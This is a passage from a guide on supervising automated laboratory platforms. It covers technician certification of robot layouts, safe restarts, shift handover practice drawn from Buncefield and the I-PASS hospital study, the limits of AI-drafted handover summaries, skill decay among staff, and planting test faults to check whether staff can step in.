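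Möller and colleagues point out that a remote agent cannot check whether someone prepared a stock solution or whether a particular vial is full. RoBridge therefore requires a named technician on site to compare the agent's proposed layout with the machine and certify it.

The software first rejects impossible layouts, such as those with two vials in one position or more liquid than a holder allows. It also verifies the check digit in each chemical's registry number, which catches many typing errors before they reach a person. A window then opens on the robot's own computer, where remote users cannot reach it. The technician logs in with a PIN, corrects the list of vials until it matches what is in the machine, and confirms it under their own name. If the technician cancels, nothing changes. A tamper-evident log records the confirmation, so anyone who later questions a result can find out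 who checked the layout.

The list already contains the layout the agent requested, so a tired technician can glance at it, see nothing odd and confirm it. Software can block an impossible layout, but it would accept two swapped bottles because that layout is also valid. Scanning a barcode on each bottle would catch a swap, and weighing the bottles would catch the missing 4 millilitres. On a platform without scanners or balances, the technician could fill in a blank list from what is on the machine, and the software could highlight any differences from its record.

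When a run pauses because it needs help with its samples, RoBridge resumes the experiment as soon as the technician submits the corrected layout. This can set the machine moving, so the technician should finish work at the machine and close the enclosure before submitting it.

### Restarting

The planner's records need checking as well as the robot's. During the flow-chemistry campaign, the optimisation software timed out after the 18th valid result, before suggesting another experiment. The agent confirmed that the robot was idle with nothing queued, and that the planner held exactly 18 results and no outstanding suggestion. It then wrote a restart program that would run only if the planner still had 18 results and no outstanding suggestion, and that prevented an old failed suggestion from being reused by mistake.

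Without such checks, a restart could run the same experiment twice, count one result as two, or attach a new result to an old recipe. Repeated experiments also need new labels. When the agent reran a failed measurement earlier in the campaign, it kept the recipe but gave the sample a new label, so the rejected reading and the valid one stayed separate.

A laboratory can resume a run in the middle or begin again from a known state. Resuming saves time and reagents, and suits a brief fault after which nobody has touched the samples. Starting again is better after a dropped vial and an hour of manual work. RoBridge takes this more cautious approach if its own process dies during a campaign, marking unfinished experiments as failed and waiting for a technician to certify the layout. Someone then has to submit the experiments again. This wastes some good samples but avoids relying on guesses about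 what happened while the program was down.

Before reconnecting the power and air, the deputy removes the tools, closes the enclosure, and makes sure nobody is near the arm. European machinery law allows equipment in automatic mode to restart by itself after a stop only if this does not create a hazard, so the platform should stay still when the power returns until someone deliberately starts it. The first experiment should be a control that tests the heater, gripper, dispensing and analysis together. The planner should receive no new results until the control passes.

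The control takes an hour to heat and more time to measure. If the deputy finishes the repair at 4:30 a.m., they must either stay until nearly 6:00 or leave the platform running unattended on an untested repair. Unless platform time is very scarce, it makes more sense for the deputy to store the surviving samples safely, leave the arm and heater locked off, and let the day staff certify the layout and restart the run.

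## Handing over between people

Any run that outlasts one person's shift depends on handovers. For example, a deputy who repairs a gripper at 4:30 a.m. and leaves the restart to the day staff has to tell them what happened. With eight-hour shifts, four days of continuous cover, like ScatterLab's, involve eleven handovers.

The people involved usually know different things. The scientist knows what the run is for and which results would change its direction, but may never have replaced a pump tube. The technician knows that worn tubing makes a pump deliver too little, but may not know why the scientist narrowed the temperature range. The person on call may know neither, especially if they cover several platforms. Night doctors are in a similar position. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* calls the start of the night shift particularly critical,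 because the doctor takes on more patients, most of them unfamiliar, with less supervision.

### What gets lost

| What the outgoing person knows | Example | What can happen if nobody passes it on |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary fix | A pump delivers 4% too little, so the technician has raised its setting by 4% | Someone replaces the worn tubing, and the pump delivers 4% too much |
| A disabled alarm | The waste-bottle alarm is off because its float sticks | The person on call expects a warning that will never come |
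| Doubtful samples | A control failed in one batch | Someone releases the results to the planner |
| A promised action | The technician has agreed to refill a solvent | Everyone assumes that somebody else has done it |
| The reason for a decision | The scientist capped the temperature at 75 °C because the product decomposes above that | Someone raises the cap to widen the search |

Small omissions at each handover add up over a long run. Suppose people pass on a given item at 90% of handovers. A week of 12-hour shifts has 13 handovers, so the chance that the item reaches the last person is 0.9¹³, or about 25%. A written list helps because an item stays on it until somebody closes it, and each person reads the original entry instead of relying on the previous person's memory.

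People also leave out information that seems obvious to them. In interviews reported in *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units*, staff said they saw the same patients so often that they did not need to pass everything on. One nursing technician described a case in which nobody told the incoming colleague that a patient was not receiving the blood thinner heparin. Laboratory technicians who work with the same platform every day could easily do the same.

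### Process plants and the Buncefield explosion

In *Shift handover*, the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, divides a handover into three parts: the outgoing person prepares, the two people exchange information, and the incoming person cross-checks it while taking over. The exchange should be face to face, use both speech and writing, and let both people ask questions. HSE says most of the accidents caused by poor communication at handover involved planned maintenance.

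*Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013) lists the handovers that carry the most risk, including those after a long absence, between experienced and inexperienced staff, during a plant upset, in the middle of maintenance, and while a safety system is out of use. An evening handover in a laboratory can easily meet two or three of these conditions at once.

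*Buncefield*, the official report by the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, describes an accident at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. Tank 912 was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. Its level gauge stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the filling did not work. The tank overflowed, and the explosion that followed injured more than 40 people.

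Contractors had already repaired the gauge several times, but it kept sticking. *The Buncefield Incident* (2013) found no evidence of an effective system for logging faults in the control room. Each shift could therefore treat a recurring fault as a new one.

Wilkinson, who worked on the investigation, concluded that poor handovers contributed significantly to the accident. They usually lasted about ten minutes and followed no agreed structure, and the pipeline log had no proper section for the busiest pipeline. On the Saturday, one supervisor covered two jobs, and in the evening he handed both back to the person he had taken them over from. Wilkinson and Lardner point out that when the same two people alternate, a mistaken belief can pass back and forth without anyone questioning it. By that night, the control-room staff shared a mistaken belief about which pipeline was feeding which tank.

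An investigation like this can identify a plausible cause but cannot measure how many accidents better handovers would prevent. A working switch should have stopped the filling whatever the supervisors believed. The guidance is also based on less research than its wide adoption suggests. Wilkinson and Lardner found little original work since Lardner's 1992 study. Much of the advice in medicine, aviation and spaceflight draws on that study, so agreement between these fields is weak evidence that the advice is right.

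### The I-PASS study in hospitals

A hospital study, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), provides much better evidence. The researchers introduced a handover programme for trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The programme's name, I-PASS, is a reminder of what to cover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats back the important points.

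The researchers measured errors for six months at each hospital, spent six months introducing the programme, and then measured again for six months at the same time of year. They reviewed 10,740 admissions in all.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm caused by errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The first two rates fell by 23% and 30%. The third, which better handovers should not affect, barely changed, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

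The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in, though the doctors who classified the incidents did not. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and without the hospital that improved most, the overall reduction would have been about 17%. Medication errors, the largest category, did not fall significantly. The programme also combined the reminder with workshops, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the results don't show how much a laboratory would gain by copying only the form.

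A later study of orthopaedic surgery suggests that improvements in handovers can last. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 handovers and found that eight of nine targeted elements improved and were still better 18 months later. Readmissions and the other clinical outcomes they compared did not change significantly.

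### Clinical laboratories and shared facilities

Clinical laboratories, which run around the clock, already treat handover as a formal duty. One laboratory's policy, *Shift to Shift Communication* (2019), requires incoming staff to take a report from the people they relieve. The University of Toledo Medical Center's *Documentation and Communication at Change of Shift* (2025) requires everyone involved to document information that could significantly affect patient care. These policies are useful models for a handover form, but they are not evidence that formal handovers reduce errors.

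Handovers are also harder at shared research facilities because visitors come and go. Most of ScatterLab's operators were new to such facilities, so some handovers there probably paired an experienced person with a newcomer. In a cloud laboratory, where customers run experiments remotely on a provider's equipment, the scientist and technician may never meet. Under a checklist from the Mars rover missions, which Wilkinson and Lardner reproduce, an incoming person who cannot meet the outgoing one needs some other way to ask questions, such as a phone call.

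### A procedure and one night's record

A laboratory can adapt this advice into five steps:

1. The outgoing person fills in the record from the logs and a walk round the platform.
2. Both people compare the record with the equipment. If one of them is elsewhere, they do this on a video call.
3. The incoming person explains in their own words what is wrong, when to stop the run and what they may restart.
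4. The outgoing person corrects any misunderstanding, and both sign the record with the time. Responsibility passes at that moment.
5. The incoming person opens the live display and confirms that a test alarm reaches their phone.

Wilkinson and Lardner suggest up to 30 minutes for a handover between 12-hour shifts, and less for simple processes.

The example below is for a platform that heats batches of eight vials for a scientist named Moreau. Each batch takes 90 minutes. At 6 p.m. on Thursday, the technician, Hughes, hands over to Patel, who is on call from home.

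| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the catalyst recipe with the highest yield |
| Current state | Running normally. Batch 14 started at 5:10 p.m. and ends at 6:40 |
| Changes since the last handover | Moreau cut the maximum temperature from 90 °C to 75 °C because the product decomposes above 75 °C |
| Open faults | Pump 2 has worn tubing. The float in the waste bottle sticks |
| Temporary changes | Pump 2 set 4% high since 3:25 p.m., checked by weighing. Waste alarm off since 3:40 p.m. Both end when Hughes replaces the parts on Friday |
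| Doubtful samples | All of batch 12, because its control failed. The planner does not have the results. The controls in batches 11 and 13 passed |
| Next deadline | The platform stops by itself after batch 20, at 3:40 a.m. It needs solvent before batch 21 |
| Promised actions | Hughes: replace the tubing and float and refill the solvent at 8:30 a.m. Moreau: decide by 10 a.m. whether to repeat batch 12 |
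| Conditions for stopping | Automatic: control yield outside 63–81%, or block above 80 °C. Patel: any leak on camera, or any fault on pump 2 |
| Who may authorise a restart | Patel, once, after a lost network connection, if the camera shows nobody at the bench and nothing out of place. After any other stop, Hughes, once the layout is certified. Only Moreau may release batch 12 or change the temperature limit |

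The record should give Patel enough detail to check the reasoning. The remaining 250 millilitres of solvent is enough for six more batches at 40 millilitres each. Hughes emptied the five-litre waste bottle at 5:45 p.m., and the run can add at most 2.1 litres before it stops, so the missing alarm is acceptable tonight. It would not be acceptable if someone extended the run.

During the read-back, Patel says he will come in if the waste alarm calls him. Hughes reminds him that the alarm is off, and they look at the empty bottle together. If Patel had signed the form without a read-back, neither of them would have noticed the misunderstanding.

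In the morning, Patel hands the run back with the same record. If he restarted the platform at 1 a.m., he adds the time, the cause and what he saw on the camera. Hughes then checks the platform before closing any item, and removes the 4% correction when the new tubing goes in.

### Summaries written by AI

Software could draft much of this record, because the logs already contain the batch numbers, times and temperatures. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) tested drafts of this kind in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*. Thirteen students played a computer game for ten minutes, fetching items and carrying messages for five patients. They then had five minutes to write notes for a successor. The game's log recorded movements and deliveries but, by design, not conversations, so it missed much of what the patients had asked for.

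Language models wrote reports from the log alone or from both the log and the notes. In some versions, software first compared the two sources fact by fact, marked contradictions and removed outdated facts. The researchers estimated how much effort each report would leave for a successor, giving triple weight to effort wasted on wrong information.

| Report | Median cost to a successor (lower is better) |
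|---|---|
| Students' own notes | 1,151 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, log only | 275 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, log and notes, compared first | 370 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, log and notes, given directly | 773 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, log and notes, compared first | 233 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, log and notes, given directly | 203 |

When GPT-4.1 mini, the older model, received both sources directly, it repeated the students' mistakes and invented facts. Comparing the sources first reduced the penalty for wrong information from 180 to 46, before tripling. The newer model did about as well without this step, so a laboratory using a recent model may not need it for accuracy, though it would still help staff trace a statement to its source.

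With the older model, reports that used the students' notes covered more of what a successor needed, but they also contained errors that the log could not reveal. The log-only reports had a lower total cost partly because the researchers chose to count each error three times. Nobody actually took over the game, so all these costs are estimates of what a successor would have faced.

The game's log was also always correct, but a laboratory's log may contain errors. If equipment fails silently, an AI summary will probably repeat the wrong data. At Buncefield, a summary of the gauge readings could have described a steady level while the tank was filling.

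Some of what a successor needs to know isn't in any log. On average, 35% of the clauses in the students' notes were advice, warnings or other lessons from experience, and the system largely left these out. In the example above, a log would show that someone changed pump 2's setting, but not that they did so because the tubing was worn, or that Hughes had promised to replace it. A model working from that log might also write "no waste alarms since 3:40 p.m.", which would be true but dangerously misleading.

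Bishop and colleagues also cite a trial in several hospitals in which AI drafts of handover documents saved nurses time, though they had to verify every draft. In another study they cite, emergency staff found that AI summaries omitted or mischaracterised information. A laboratory should therefore include checking time when it estimates how much time a summary saves.

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of AI tools for analysing computer logs, warns that a plausible summary with little evidence behind it can mislead users, and favours outputs that link to the underlying records. In a laboratory, each line of an AI-drafted handover note could link to its log entry. The outgoing person should write down temporary changes, doubts, promises and reasons before seeing the draft, because a fluent summary could make an incomplete record look complete.

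Staff should keep the raw logs as well. If the results of batch 13 look odd on Friday, Moreau will need the exact time of the pump correction and the amounts dispensed before and after it, which a summary may omit. The logs cannot show whether the waste bottle is really empty or the tubing has begun to leak, so Hughes and Patel still have to inspect both.

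## Keeping people familiar with the process and testing that they can step in

The person on call can learn from a good handover that a pump's tubing is worn, but still has to know how worn tubing affects the results and how to replace it. Stepping in requires several abilities, which fade for different reasons.

| What the person needs | Example | Why it fades | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
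| Manual technique | Pipetting a sticky liquid without trapping a bubble | Lack of practice, usually slowly | Doing the task by hand |
| Diagnostic skill | Telling a blocked needle from a bad stock solution | Lack of practice, often faster | Working through unfamiliar faults |
| Knowledge of this platform | Knowing which valve vents the gripper | Forgetting, and changes to the equipment | A walk-through after each change |
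| Awareness of the current run | Knowing that batch 12 is in quarantine | Every new run starts from nothing | A handover and the live display |

Stepping in takes both manual skill and current knowledge of the equipment, and people waste time if they practise whichever they haven't lost. A chemist back from three weeks' holiday can still pipette, but may not know that a technician has moved the gripper's air valve.

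### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. It measured the loss as *d*, the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation. Immediately after training, *d* was −0.01, and after more than a year without practice it was −1.4. If scores are normally distributed, that loss would put the average person at about the 8th percentile of newly trained people. People lost less skill at physical tasks than at cognitive ones. Most of the data (88%) came from psychology experiments, not workplaces.

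A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gain in speed after about 13 months. Someone who returns to the bench after half a year may therefore work at close to their old pace but make more mistakes.

Those figures are averages over very different tasks, and the rate of loss may depend on the task's complexity and whether people use the skill occasionally. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) covered only research relevant to organisational training, which is closer to a laboratory's situation. Its 111 results showed a moderate overall loss (−0.38) but no clear linear relationship with the time since training, so it would be a mistake to treat 6.5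 months as the point at which a skill is lost.

Real faults give people some practice, but less as equipment improves. If a platform needs a full manual restart four times a year and five people share the on-call rota equally, each person handles one restart every 15 months on average. In any given six months, a particular person has a 67% chance of handling none.

### Airline pilots without their automation

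Pilots faced the problem of fading skills before laboratories did. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They had kept most of their skill at controlling the aircraft, but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

Airline pilots fly regularly, but they may lose skill at tasks that automation does for them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation turned off. Only two of the pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display off, but the group's hand-flying was mostly sound, if rusty.

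Navigation was worse. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and missed approach with no significant error. The pilots could still tune the radio equipment, but they made serious errors by failing to consult the chart, work out where the aircraft was or decide what to do next.

The researchers also planted three instrument faults and, without telling the pilots, disabled the warnings that would normally have reported them.

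| Planted fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to stalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many still followed the faulty instrument. Pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

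The researchers also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and struggled longer with the false airspeed readings (0.76). This may mean that following the automation closely maintains the underlying skill. The study had 16 pilots and no comparison group, so the result may also mean that some people are more attentive than others.

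The findings suggest that laboratories should spend more practice time on diagnosis than on technique. They provide little evidence about staff called in from home, who have no automation to follow between calls.

### Doctors before and after AI

The most publicised recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths. The centres used the software only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction.

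Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after they began, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may find less. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their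 habits.

The workload objection is weaker than it looks, because the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the counts suggest. The counts leave out screening colonoscopies, and Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its bowel-screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. But the suspension may also have changed which patients came. The effect remained after adjusting for age and sex, though the patients could have differed in other ways.

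Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, though chance could explain that difference. The result is equally consistent with a loss of skill that the software partly offset and with a change in patients that lowered detection with or without the AI.

Two prospective studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection without AI held steady over three years and 4,712 matched patients at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its rooms. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had 13 doctors perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

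| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' 36.3% rate overstates what they retained, because the mix of doctors changed. The three with the lowest starting rates did 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies before AI, but only 56 of the 476 after it. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the group showed no significant improvement on its starting rate. The experienced doctors showed no significant change either, but the study could have missed a moderate one, since its confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian and Polish results therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

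The colonoscopy studies are only weak evidence that unaided performance falls, but they give laboratories a reason to measure it. They may also understate the risk in a laboratory, because a doctor using AI still steers the camera and examines the bowel, while a chemist using a robot may stop doing experiments.

A laboratory that is about to automate a procedure should first record how accurately its staff do it by hand. Without that baseline, nobody will be able to tell later whether the staff have got worse at it.

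### Does automation free time for better skills?

Laboratory staff can lose some skills without harm. A chemist who no longer pipettes all day could learn how the planner's statistical model works or how to interpret a diffraction pattern. The errors that critics found at the A-Lab were largely in the analysis, where better pipetting would not have prevented them.

The argument depends on automation freeing up time. Barbara Ribeiro, Robert Meckin, Andrew Balmer and Philip Shapira examined this in synthetic biology laboratories and found that routine work persisted, as the University of Manchester's *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?* recounts. Researchers checked, shared and standardised data, and prepared, repaired and supervised robots. Some tasks took more time than before, which Ribeiro and colleagues call amplification, and new kinds of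 task appeared, which they call diversification.

This weakens the claim about free time, but it partly helps supervision. People who prepare and repair a robot every week stay familiar with the platform. However, they get little practice at the chemistry, and a more reliable robot would give them less practice at repairs too.

Free time also doesn't improve supervision by itself. In Casner's study, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when using autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand without guidance. A laboratory that wants its chemists to learn data analysis has to schedule time for it.

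A sensible compromise is to keep the manual skills that an intervention might need and let the others go, such as pipetting 384 wells in an hour. The intervention log is the place to start when deciding which skills to keep. If staff have had to remake a stock solution by hand four times this year, everyone on the rota should be able to do it.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some of an experienced person's knowledge is tacit, meaning it is hard to put into words, such as how a part feels when it is seated properly. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on scientific work in fields including nuclear fusion, neuroscience and biochemistry, asking where AI could help them.

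A fusion scientist said there was not always a clear right or wrong in judging data. He had to decide whether the surroundings or the instrument had affected a measurement enough to repeat it. He also said his laboratory had "a lot of tribal knowledge". Some laboratories kept shelves of binders that often went unread, and junior scientists struggled with local practices when no mentor was nearby. A primate researcher's supervisor sometimes inspected equipment a week after the researcher had built it, by which time the researcher had forgotten what he had done.

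The interviews were about AI assistants, most participants were early in their careers, and the researchers did not watch them do the work live. The interviews are decent evidence that this knowledge exists and is difficult to pass on, but they cannot show that automation destroys it.

Some simple measures may help keep people familiar with the process. A biochemist wanted software that would warn her at the step where a colleague had once made a mistake and tell her how the colleague had solved it. A laboratory can do this without AI by attaching a note to that step in the procedure. It can also have a mentor watch a trainee's work as it happens, since feedback a week later comes too late.

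### Staff who never did the experiment by hand

Refresher training is meant for people who have already learned a skill. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for hand-flying depends on pilots having mastered it first, and may not hold if airlines cut back early training. New laboratory staff may never have mastered the work by hand. Bainbridge foresaw this problem when the first generation of plant operators still had manual experience to draw on.

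Working beside automation does not seem to give people this familiarity. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while the software highlighted them, but showed no measurable benefit after it was removed. Similarly, a technician who has watched a robot make a thousand samples may not know what the mixture should look like halfway through.

New staff should do the whole experiment by hand, including the measurement and the calculation of the result, before they go on the rota. They should make some common mistakes on purpose, such as leaving out an ingredient or adding 20% too little, and see how each affects the reading. They are then more likely to recognise the same patterns in the robot's data.

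Trainees should also keep practising after their first success. Arthur and colleagues report that earlier reviews considered this extra practice, called overlearning, the most important influence on how well people retain a skill. How much to require is a judgement. If a trainee needs six attempts to make a control sample within the laboratory's limits, it would be reasonable to require three more good ones.

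### A training schedule

No study has established how often the supervisors of self-driving laboratories need to practise. The schedule below takes what it can from other fields.

| Activity | Suggested interval | Basis for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Make and measure a control batch by hand | Every three months | Half of gains in accuracy disappear in about 6.5 months on average; how much loss to accept is a judgement |
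| Diagnose simulated faults | Every month | Pilots' cognitive skills had faded after four months; monthly is a judgement |
| Restart the platform under supervision | Before the first on-call shift, then every three months | Judgement |
| Swap roles for a day | Every two months | Judgement |
| Walk through any change to the platform | Before the next on-call shift | The old knowledge is wrong as soon as the equipment changes |

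If the manual batch takes four hours, the fault exercise one hour and the restart two hours, the first three activities take each person 36 hours a year, or roughly one working week. A person who has just dealt with a real fault can skip the matching exercise.

In a manual run, a person makes the same control recipe that the robot makes. If the two results differ, either the person or the robot has a problem, so the exercise also checks the equipment.

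Simulated faults for training can come from the laboratory's own log. The trainee sees the readings and images from a past fault, commits to a diagnosis, and names a check that could prove it wrong before seeing the answer. Naming the check gives practice in what many of Casner's pilots failed to do. The cases should vary, and some should have no fault, or people will learn to find one every time.

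These exercises need no equipment. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1994 meta-analysis in which mental rehearsal helped, particularly with cognitive tasks. They also report that people tend to remember a skill better in conditions similar to those they learned it in. On-call staff should therefore do some of the exercises at home, on the laptop and remote display they would use at night.

In a supervised restart after a planned stop, the trainee carries out every step from making the platform safe to running the first control. An experienced colleague watches and speaks up only to prevent harm or damage. Anyone who may have to steer the robot arm remotely needs separate practice, since the novices in the telerobotic trials did not all succeed until their sixth round.

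Staff can rotate between roles. For example, a scientist might spend a day replacing tubing and refilling reagents while a technician helps plan the next batch. Each learns some of what the other would leave out of a handover. Rotation should not go so far that nobody knows any platform well.

Changes to the platform, such as a new gripper or a software update, can make an old habit dangerous. If valve 3 used to vent the gripper and now feeds the dispenser, an experienced person may be quicker than a newcomer to open it by mistake. Everyone on the rota should operate the changed part once, because an email about the change is easy to skim.

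### Planting faults safely

Training gives people the chance to learn, but only a test can show whether they would find a fault and deal with it. The most direct test is to plant one. Casner's team could do this freely because a simulator cannot crash, but a laboratory needs some rules:

1. Use water, dye or sealed vials, and keep the results away from the planner.
2. Have one person, the controller, who knows the fault, watches throughout and can end the test at any time.
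3. Leave every alarm and limit that protects people switched on.
4. End the test at once if a real fault occurs.
5. Have a second person confirm that the planted fault is gone before real work resumes.

The fifth rule matters because a test fault that nobody removes becomes a silent failure. If the controller sets a pump 20% low and leaves without resetting it, the next real batch will be wrong.

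| Planted fault | How to plant it | What a good response includes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost device | Unplug a sensor that the test run does not need | Finding out which device is missing and what the platform is doing before restarting |
| Short dispense | Set a pump to deliver 20% too little | Noticing the low control and weighing a dispense |
| Swapped bottles | Exchange two bottles of dyed water | Comparing the labels with the layout before certifying it |
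| Frozen reading | Show an old temperature on the display, with the heater off | Noticing that the value never changes and using a second thermometer |

Some tests should be unannounced, because an announced test shows only whether people can find a fault when they are looking for one, not whether they would look without warning. Staff should agree to the tests in advance but not know when they will happen.

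Unannounced test calls at night should be rare. If a laboratory has four real callouts a year and adds twelve tests, three calls in four will be tests, and people may reasonably assume that the next one is too. With one test call a year, the share would be one in five. The controller can end the test once the person has accepted the call, looked at the data and decided whether to travel, so that nobody drives in half asleep for an exercise. Most unannounced tests can instead be faults that raise no alarm, for people to find on daytime visits.

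### What to measure

A single pass or fail hides too much. Casner's pilots noticed a problem in 47 of 48 cases but diagnosed it correctly in only 37, so a test that scored noticing alone would have given them 98%. A laboratory should record four things:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the person noticed without a prompt, and how long after the fault began |
| Time to acknowledge | The time from the first call until somebody accepts it |
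| Correct diagnosis | The first cause the person names, what they checked, and when they reached the right answer |
| Safe restart | Whether they made the platform safe, certified the layout and ran a control before resuming |

Suppose a platform is mixing 1 millilitre of dye with 4 of water. The controller sets the dye pump to deliver only 0.8 millilitres and switches off the alarm that normally reports a failed control sample. A technician arrives for a routine visit at 2:00 p.m., and by 2:06 she has noticed that the control sample's colour is about 17% too weak.

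She suspects old dye, so she prepares a fresh bottle and reruns the control. At 3:10 the result is still 17% too weak. She weighs a single dispense, finds 0.8 grams instead of 1.0, and corrects the pump. She then checks three more dispenses, certifies the layout and restarts with a control at 3:40.

She passes the detection and safe restart parts of the test. Nobody called her, so there is no acknowledgement time to record. She lost about an hour to a wrong first diagnosis, although weighing a dispense takes two minutes. The remedy is to put weighing first on the checklist for a weak control, which will help her colleagues too. If managers used the result to discipline her instead, staff would soon be warning one another of upcoming tests.

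### What 30 clean tests prove

Suppose a laboratory plants 30 faults and its staff find them all. If the tests are independent, the arithmetic is the same as for random audits. At a true miss rate of 10%, the chance of no misses in 30 tests is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The highest miss rate, *p*, that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance exactly 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

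So a perfect record in 30 tests still allows a true miss rate of about 10%. A few misses raise the limit quickly.

| Misses in 30 tests | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 14.9% |
| 2 | 19.5% |

Bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 tests without a miss. At one test a month, even 30 tests would take two and a half years, and by then some of the staff and much of the equipment would have changed.

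The result also applies only to the mix of people and faults that the laboratory tested. If six people each pass five tests, any one of them could still have a miss rate of up to 45%. Thirty tests with unplugged sensors don't show how often people would miss swapped bottles. Repeating one fault also violates the assumption that the tests are independent, since people remember the last test and tell their colleagues about it.

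Recording how long staff take to answer test calls tells a laboratory more than recording only whether they passed. If staff answer all of 30 independent test calls, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that at least 90% of calls under the same conditions will be answered within the longest time it recorded. If that time was 25 minutes and the call plan allows 10 minutes before the deputy is called, the plan needs changing, even though everyone passed.

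A test that staff fail is often more useful than one they pass, because it identifies something to fix. If they don't notice that a pump has been set to dispense too little liquid, for example, the laboratory can add a weighing step, train everyone to use it, and plant the same fault in a different pump a month later.
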